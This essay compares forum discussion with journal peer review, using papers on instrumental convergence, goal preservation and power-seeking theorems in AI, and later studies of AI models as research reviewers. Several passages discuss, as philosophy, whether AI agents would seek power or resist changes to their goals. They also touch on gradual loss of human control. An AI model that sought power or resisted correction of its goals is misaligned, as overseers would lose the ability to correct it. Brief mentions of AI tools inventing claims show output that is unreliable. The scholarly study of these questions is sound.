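Gallow (2023) posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 14 June to get feedback. Gallow wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI.

The most searching comment was about plans with many steps. Gallow had applied his result about pairs of options to whole plans, concluding that any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. The commenter accepted this but asked the separate question of how often the best plan *begins* with a step such as improving technology.

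An invented example shows how the two can differ. A machine on a straight track has two moves. It can go one metre left or right with each move, or use the first move to get an engine that makes the second ten metres long. Its goal is equally likely to be ending as far right as possible or as far left as possible. "Engine, then right" ends farther right than "right, then right", so the first plan is better for one goal and the second is better for the other, and each is equally likely to be preferred. Yet the machine's best plan begins with the engine whichever goal it has.

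If each sequence of moves instead gets its own independent random value, as in Gallow's model, the engine is the best first move only a third of the time, no more often than a step to the left or right. The dispute is therefore about whether to treat the values as independent. Other commenters made a good case against doing so, arguing that similar worlds should usually have similar values. For example, a machine that wants to be ten metres to the right will probably be fairly happy with nine. Without independence, Gallow's result about pairs still holds if mirror-image desires remain equally likely, but his conclusion that most of Bostrom's list is not convergent does not.

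Gallow replied to the objection before the commenter refined it, saying that two biases have opposite effects. More plans begin with a step that opens up further choices, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he had "no idea" which effect would be larger. He seems not to have answered the refined version. When another reader doubted that his models correspond to reality, Gallow suggested objecting to the random desires. He said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, out of charity to the thesis, and asked what should replace it.

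One commenter who agreed with Gallow's conclusion answered that the only distribution of goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that the actual training of AI systems produces, and that it is far from obvious that those goals would be dangerous. Gallow had set a similar worry aside at the start, and he ends by calling for empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have. The challenge is at least as serious for Bostrom's defenders, who need to explain what "a wide range" of goals means before they can say what most agents would do.

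Other comments were less useful. One reader had seen only the abstract, and another had skipped around. A third, who had not read the whole draft, criticised claims that appeared in a newsletter's summary but that Gallow does not make. Someone doubted that any distribution could meet Gallow's conditions if the number of possible worlds were unbounded, although Gallow had assumed a finite number in a footnote.

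The paper changed very little after this. The manuscript under the published title has the same propositions, examples and conclusions as Gallow's draft, nearly word for word. One reader had found the argument hard to follow and asked for two or three pages of plainer introduction, which Gallow did not add. He also kept a long puzzle about paperclips and a perfect predictor that the most probing commenter had thought irrelevant, and he did not address the objection about first steps. That commenter had come back to the draft some time after it appeared, so the objection may have arrived too late. Gallow thanks colleagues and audiences at talks in the acknowledgements but does not mention the forums. The journal's abstract also contains a garbled phrase that is not in the draft.

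### The timing problem

In a later paper in the same journal, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject even the item that Gallow confirmed, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Rhys Southan, who announced the paper on the EA Forum as Rhyss (2025), explained that it came out of a project through the Global Priorities Institute and the Future Impact Group, and that all three authors had been in a reading group led by Adam Bales. Thorstad does not appear to have featured the paper in his series.

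The argument relies on a distinction between taking suitable means to one's ends and having good reasons for those ends. Instrumental convergence concerns only means, so an agent goes wrong in the relevant sense only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. One example in the LessWrong discussion was Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Because she no longer has the goal, she has not failed at anything she is trying to do.

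Several LessWrong readers thought that an agent like Ronya is irrational on Monday. One described Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the first day she wants a blue wall but doesn't press the button, although doing so is a necessary means to getting one. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this "delay objection". They hold that means-rationality permits people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail. The critic replied that Marian is irrational because she doesn't take a necessary means while she still has the goal, not because she eventually fails.

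The critic seems to be right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue. She would have nothing to lose if all she wanted was to satisfy whatever goals she had at the time, but that is a different goal. Another reader made the point with the example of a paperclip maker choosing between two actions. Both produce ten paperclips now, but one also makes the agent want cakes instead of paperclips. An agent that looks only at the next step will be indifferent, while one that judges the whole future by its present goal will avoid the change because it would mean fewer paperclips later.

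Southan replied that the argument was not about any particular utility function and did not predict what an agent would do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and said the paper's claim was only that abandoning one is not *irrational*. This concession considerably weakens the abstract, in which Southan, Ward and Semler call it false that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so helps it achieve them. If keeping a goal usually does help, an agent that chooses the most effective means will usually keep it.

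Gallow's agent ranks complete histories by its present desires, so it takes into account what it would lose by changing them. Southan, Ward and Semler hold that an agent has no reason to pursue a goal once it has given it up. One LessWrong reader doubted that something an agent can drop so easily is a goal, since having a goal normally involves wanting it achieved. Southan agreed that this point needed more work and was already writing another paper about it.

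Another reader argued that an AI might care about its aims the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and so would resist changes to them. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a claim about what AI systems will be like, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for any rational agent. The paper could therefore refute Bostrom's thesis even if much of the practical danger remains.

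### What the scrutiny changed

One reader complained that the abstract did not contain the paper's actual argument, and that "timing" was the wrong name for it. Southan largely agreed. An earlier version had been more about timing, but after the journal asked for a revision, a supervisor's feedback persuaded Southan that timing was not the real issue, and Southan changed the argument. Southan kept the title, worried that the journal might treat a retitled manuscript as a different paper, but later thought this might have been too cautious. By the time of the LessWrong discussion, it was too late to change the abstract. The reader blamed the incentives of academic publishing.

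Journal review gave Southan, Ward and Semler a chance to improve their argument, but the improvement came from a supervisor, and they kept a misleading title because they feared the review process. Gallow's referees accepted a paper with a gap that a forum reader later described clearly. The referees may have seen the gap and thought it tolerable, but their reports are not public. On both papers, some forum readers raised objections as good as one would hope for from a specialist, while others commented without having read the work. The authors did not have to act on any of these comments. Gallow could have revised the paper but barely did, and Southan posted after acceptance, when nobody could change the text.

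Two papers are not enough to settle which kind of scrutiny is better. Both were written by philosophers and refereed at the same journal, so they don't show what happens to unrefereed forum writing, which is what Thorstad mainly objects to.

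## How forum writers have answered

Thorstad announces new work on the EA Forum, where readers have responded to both his arguments and his views about publishing. Few of those who responded do research on AI alignment. Jonas Hallgren, who works on AI safety, wrote a long comment on 18 December 2024 under Thorstad's blog update of 15 December.

### Hallgren's objections and Thorstad's choice of targets

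Hallgren's main complaint was about "What power-seeking theorems do not show", a working paper in which Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems meant to prove that many kinds of artificial agent would seek power. Hallgren agreed that the early arguments for power-seeking were not fully true, but said Thorstad had left out later work, such as a paper by Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that competition between developers will favour AI systems that are good at surviving and spreading, much as natural selection favours animals with those traits. His argument requires only enough competition for power-seeking systems to outlast the others, whether or not power is useful for almost every goal.

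Hallgren also suggested defining power-seeking as minimising free energy. In the theory of active inference, living things act to keep what they sense close to what they expect, and free energy roughly measures the mismatch. Thorstad replied that he didn't mind which definition people used, provided that seeking power in that sense would catastrophically disempower humanity. If nearly every system minimises free energy, the fact that an AI does so is no sign that it will disempower anyone. He had the same objection to the best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which define power roughly as the ability to achieve valuable outcomes. He called their results mathematically sophisticated, but thought it would take a further argument to show that seeking power in this sense leads to catastrophe.

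The next day Hallgren accepted that the free-energy version was a tautology and did not help to show existential risk. Hallgren still thought that research with weak foundations might be worth funding, because transformative AI will arrive only once, and pointed to Paul Christiano's scenario in which people lose control gradually, without a runaway intelligence explosion. The exchange made the disagreement much clearer in two days, which few journals could do.

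In his reply to Hallgren, Thorstad also explained how he chooses which arguments to criticise. He said he had omitted Hendrycks because an academic paper treats one topic in depth and the evolutionary argument needs its own paper. But he added that his choice is "largely driven" by whether an argument's proponents can publish it in top journals and conferences. He said academics tend to doubt arguments that have not met this standard and gain little in their careers from answering them. He had written about the singularity hypothesis, on which self-improving AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people, and about power-seeking because well-regarded philosophers had defended them or because they had appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He would be happy to discuss the evolutionary argument if it met the standard, but doubted that it would.

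Thorstad took a similar view of two forum posts by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that Hallgren had asked about. He wanted to see them written up as research papers, because philosophers usually regard internet posts as outreach and doubt that the research behind them has been done. He also answered briefly that longtermists had not yet found a plausible way to speed up progress. Hallgren replied that, as far as Hallgren could remember, Ord had concluded that reducing existential risk is worth much more than speeding up progress. If that is right, Thorstad's answer missed Ord's main point.

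The rule saves a lot of effort. Thorstad spends months on a paper, and a published argument gives him a fixed and fairly careful statement to criticise, whereas someone defending a post can always say that a later post has dealt with the problem. How much the rule misses depends on how many good arguments reach a journal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 forum arguments are good, and that 10% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones end up in a top journal. About 70% of the published arguments would then be good. But 18 of the 20 good ones would remain unpublished, and 18.5% of the unpublished arguments would be good, barely below the original 20%. In a case like this, readers would have an excellent reason to read published arguments but almost no reason to think an argument unsound because it was unpublished.

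Acceptance by a leading conference also does not guarantee that readers who rely on a result understand its limits. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that the power-seeking theorems generally fail in environments that involve chance and in states where an agent can take a reversible action. The commenter said the published paper did not reasonably explain this, but did not deny that the theorems prove something useful.

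A forum post by an AI safety researcher, then a doctoral student, implies that Thorstad's rule suits policymakers better than researchers, though it doesn't mention him. The student called high-prestige peer review the best institution ever invented for seeking truth together, and thought policymakers could reasonably ignore everything else. But the student thought researchers should read unreviewed claims that would matter a great deal if true, and turn the promising ones into papers that specialists can assess.

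In practice he is less strict than the rule suggests. The longer version of his power-seeking paper discusses an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, although he considers the argument neither sophisticated nor rigorous. He included it because it had influenced some effective altruists, and cut it from the version he sent to a journal because academic readers would have expected it to be bad. He has also written at length on his blog about reports that no journal published. He therefore applies the rule much more to his papers than to his posts, so the arguments that most influence the movement may be answered only in blog posts, which he considers inferior to papers.

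Thorstad's paper on the theorems criticized work from a leading conference, but the editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* still rejected it, on the grounds that this work did not deserve a reply. Thorstad described the rejection in an EA Forum comment, posted by December 2025, in answer to a reader called Richard. If other editors feel the same, even a good forum argument may stay out of the journals because of its subject, and under his rule, Thorstad would then have no reason to examine it.

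Academics can still study the subject. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) formalizes instrumental convergence and power-seeking in an abstract decision-theoretic framework. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal contains "at least an element of truth", but may be of limited use for prediction. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad has since moved from the theorems to the leading defences of the underlying thesis, and argues that none of them establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Both papers address a more precise claim than most forum posts make, and neither finds strong support for the alarming version.

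### Have the movement's organisations ignored him?

Some readers think instead that the effective altruism movement neglects scholarship such as Thorstad's. Under the December 2024 update, a commenter with a background in philosophy told non-philosophers that *Ethics*, which published Thorstad's "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk", is to ethics roughly what *Science* or *Nature* is to the natural sciences. The commenter had the impression that the movement's leading organisations had briefly acknowledged his papers and then ignored them. The commenter wrote that Thorstad had shown that the few numerical estimates of the value of longtermist projects left out important factors, and reported seeing no new estimates since.

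David Mathers, another forum writer, finds it "disturbing" how far leading organisations seem to have ignored this work, although he thinks Thorstad pushes points in his own favour a bit far. He also disagrees with Thorstad's view that it is extreme to suppose the risk of extinction will fall to a very low level and stay there. Mathers gives at least a 25% chance that the risk would drop below 1 in 100,000 per century once humanity had settled about 60 other star systems. The disagreement matters a great deal because a constant risk of one in six per century implies an expected future of about six centuries, while a risk of 1 in 100,000 implies ten million years.

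In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David Thorstad*, Mathers asked the forum whether any leading organisation or longtermist had given something like an official answer. Nobody in the discussion produced one. A commenter who knows Thorstad well suggested this was because earlier work had already refuted every important argument in his papers. According to the commenter, people who know that work skim each paper, find nothing new and move on, while people who don't know it assume that nobody has a reply.

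The commenter's example was "The scope of longtermism", in which Thorstad argues that the best option is rarely the one that is best for the long-term future. He gives three reasons: the effects of most actions fade, their distant effects are hard to predict and may cancel out, and people are often unaware of the options that would do the most long-term good. The commenter set against this an argument by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill with two premises:

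- the best way to do good in the short term is to give to the top charity recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for cost-effective charities;
- giving to groups that help to track asteroids does more than twice as much good in the long term as the GiveWell charity does in the short term.

If both are true, then anyone deciding where to give a dollar has at least one option whose long-term benefits are larger than anything the short term offers, even if most other actions have unpredictable effects. Thorstad accepts that longtermism held when the US Congress decided to fund a survey of asteroids, but treats this as a special case. The commenter replied that the case cannot be very special if it covers every charitable donation.

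Other readers found this unconvincing because longtermists give most of their attention to AI, not asteroids, and the evidence about AI is far less precise. One also questioned the second premise, arguing that asteroid monitoring may already have enough money and that, if AI is as dangerous as many longtermists believe, the long future the monitoring is meant to protect is much less likely to exist. The commenter agreed that these objections were reasonable but pointed out that they were the reader's, not Thorstad's.

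The commenter seems to be right on that narrow point, since Thorstad's three reasons do not refute either premise. But a defence of longtermism that relies on asteroids does not support the spending that Thorstad's critics and allies disagree about. It also does not show that there were ready answers to his other papers. Thorstad said he had been too busy to consider an objection to one of them that the commenter had emailed him.

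Journals and forums also expect different things of an author. Effective altruists usually state how probable they think a hypothesis is. Thorstad does not normally do this, but when he writes for them he tries to be as precise as he can about how plausible he finds each hypothesis. In his reply to Richard, he said he leaves his own probabilities out of his papers because his arguments do not support an exact number, referees would make him remove it, and academic readers want to make up their own minds. Leaving them out is reasonable for a philosopher, but it does not help a donor. If a future of a trillion lives depends on some hypothesis, a probability of 1% leaves an expected ten billion lives at stake, while a probability of one in a trillion leaves one. A paper that calls the evidence for the hypothesis "inconclusive" is compatible with both probabilities.

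The doctoral student had a similar complaint about AI safety researchers. The student had published a theorem at a leading AI theory conference, stating that a certain kind of advanced agent will not aim to kill everyone if one of its parameters is high enough. The accompanying forum post got 22 upvotes and one comment. A reader who admired the student's research replied that the paper illustrated a problem with writing theory for referees, which is that people adopt assumptions that make a problem tractable but the result much less relevant. The student said the reader had misdescribed one of the assumptions, and the reader added a note that this was in dispute. Researchers can therefore neglect a reviewed paper because they doubt its relevance, although in this case the student heard about those doubts only after complaining publicly.

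### Paid reviews and mixed systems

In May 2026, Bouchard proposed that organisations pay outside experts to review their research plans as well as their finished drafts, because a fatal objection wastes less work if it is raised at the start. Bouchard's example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take humans. Bouchard says outside reviewers could have prevented some errors in this research and helped METR be more open about the paper's limitations. Bouchard's post does not specify the errors, and METR did not reply in the discussion. Bouchard also argues that organisations that want to persuade experts and governments have to meet their standards, whatever the organisations themselves think of academia.

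Bouchard's post about the need to pay reviewers recommended a commercial service that offered reviews within ten days and appeared to belong to the academic publisher Wiley. Clara Torres Latorre, a research mathematician who supports sending more of the movement's work to journals, commented that she had looked at the website and found no sign of Wiley, no address and several other warning signs. Bouchard corrected the post the same day and explained that Google's Gemini had wrongly confirmed the connection.

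Torres Latorre thought ten days was too short even to find a suitable referee. Journals usually give her 60 to 90 days for a review, and with editing, revisions and missed deadlines the whole process takes at least six months and sometimes years. Her last review took 10 to 15 hours, and she thought $300 to $500 would be reasonable pay for it. The commenter dan.pandori thought she was undervaluing herself and endorsed AI-generated estimates of $400 to $1,000 per reviewer. At $1,000 each, three reviews would cost $3,000, which is little compared with the salary of a researcher who has spent months on a report. Reviewers' time is harder to get than money, because they already have jobs, and Torres Latorre doubted that payment would persuade her to give up a weekend.

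In a separate discussion of the movement's faults, a researcher on existential risk proposed combining the two systems. The researcher wrote that academia has its own problems, but that peer review is probably better than deferring to blog posts as much as the movement does. One option was a journal that would accept any methodologically sound paper on existential risk, whatever its conclusion. Another was to publish drafts openly with the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, and to commission reports from broad panels before major decisions. Someone else pointed out that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, already pays outside specialists to review some of its work and publishes some of it in journals.

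Open reviews would let readers see the referees' objections, which journals rarely publish. But an organisation could still receive an unfavourable review and publish anyway, a problem Thorstad raised about the reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned. A journal devoted to existential risk could reject papers, but its editors and referees might come largely from the community whose work they were judging.

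A participant in the same discussion saw another obstacle in the lack of an agreed framework for much AI safety research. Speculative posts are easy to read because they assume so little. More rigorous work finds fewer readers because it builds on earlier results that nobody has collected in one place. If that is true, forum writers have a reason to stay vague, and a few good commenters won't change that.

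*Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, a 2026 essay by a blogger who works for the research organisation Forethought, defends the movement's existing vetting of ideas as careful, though it doesn't mention Thorstad or peer review. According to the essay, leading figures such as MacAskill and Ord test their arguments on many clever colleagues before making them public, and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* took more than a decade of full-time work. The essay also cites the movement's record, especially its early warnings about pandemics and its early conviction that AI would be enormously important.

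The warning about AI deserves a good deal of weight, because the movement took the subject seriously when most people did not, and a reader who waited for a consensus in the journals would have been late. But the movement could be right that AI would matter and still be wrong about how it might cause a catastrophe, which is what Thorstad disputes. Private discussion among colleagues also leaves out the people most likely to reject their shared assumptions. A critical commenter complained that the essay counts the movement's acceptance of longtermism as evidence of good judgement, which persuades only those who already accept longtermism. The same commenter disliked the habit of putting invented numbers into a simple model and presenting the result as a forecast. The commenter then had to withdraw a claim about another organisation because an AI tool had made the claim up.

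### AI models as reviewers

Dan.pandori expected paid review services to do a worse job than Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic. If AI models could review drafts well, most of the objections about cost and delay would disappear. The available research does not test Dan.pandori's guess, but several 2026 studies examine whether models agree with experts about which research is worth doing.

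The study closest to AI safety is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The models were tested on 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scored proposal in 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

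*TASTE* did not compare humans and models on quite equal terms. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader pointed out that the humans could talk to each other and the models could not. One of the researchers behind the test agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

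The human results also raise a problem for peer review. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, they agreed on 68% of strongly confident judgements, and on 77% when these were further limited to clear-cut pairs. The improvement was not just due to people giving in to their partners, because Baig and colleagues compared the judgements of the two researchers in each discussion with those of two others who had not taken part in it. Many of the proposals answered the same question and may have been hard to tell apart, and scoring a proposal in ten minutes is different from writing a referee's report. Still, journals normally ask referees to work separately, and these results suggest that letting them talk before they decide might make their verdicts more reliable.

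Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI models' rankings of research proposals with a human panel's. GPT-4.1, by then an old model, came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.61 for individual human reviewers. The models were closest to people on clarity and detail, and further from them on novelty and feasibility, where a referee's expertise matters most.

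*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) suggests that training can close this gap. Existing AI evaluators did about as well as chance at predicting which ideas scientists preferred. Models trained on experts' judgements did better, reaching 69% accuracy on the novelty of ideas in biology, while scientists agreed with one another 61% of the time. A reviewer trained this way would be fast and cheap, but would also learn the experts' prejudices. If philosophers dismiss arguments about AI risk without reading them closely, a model trained on their verdicts would probably dismiss them too.
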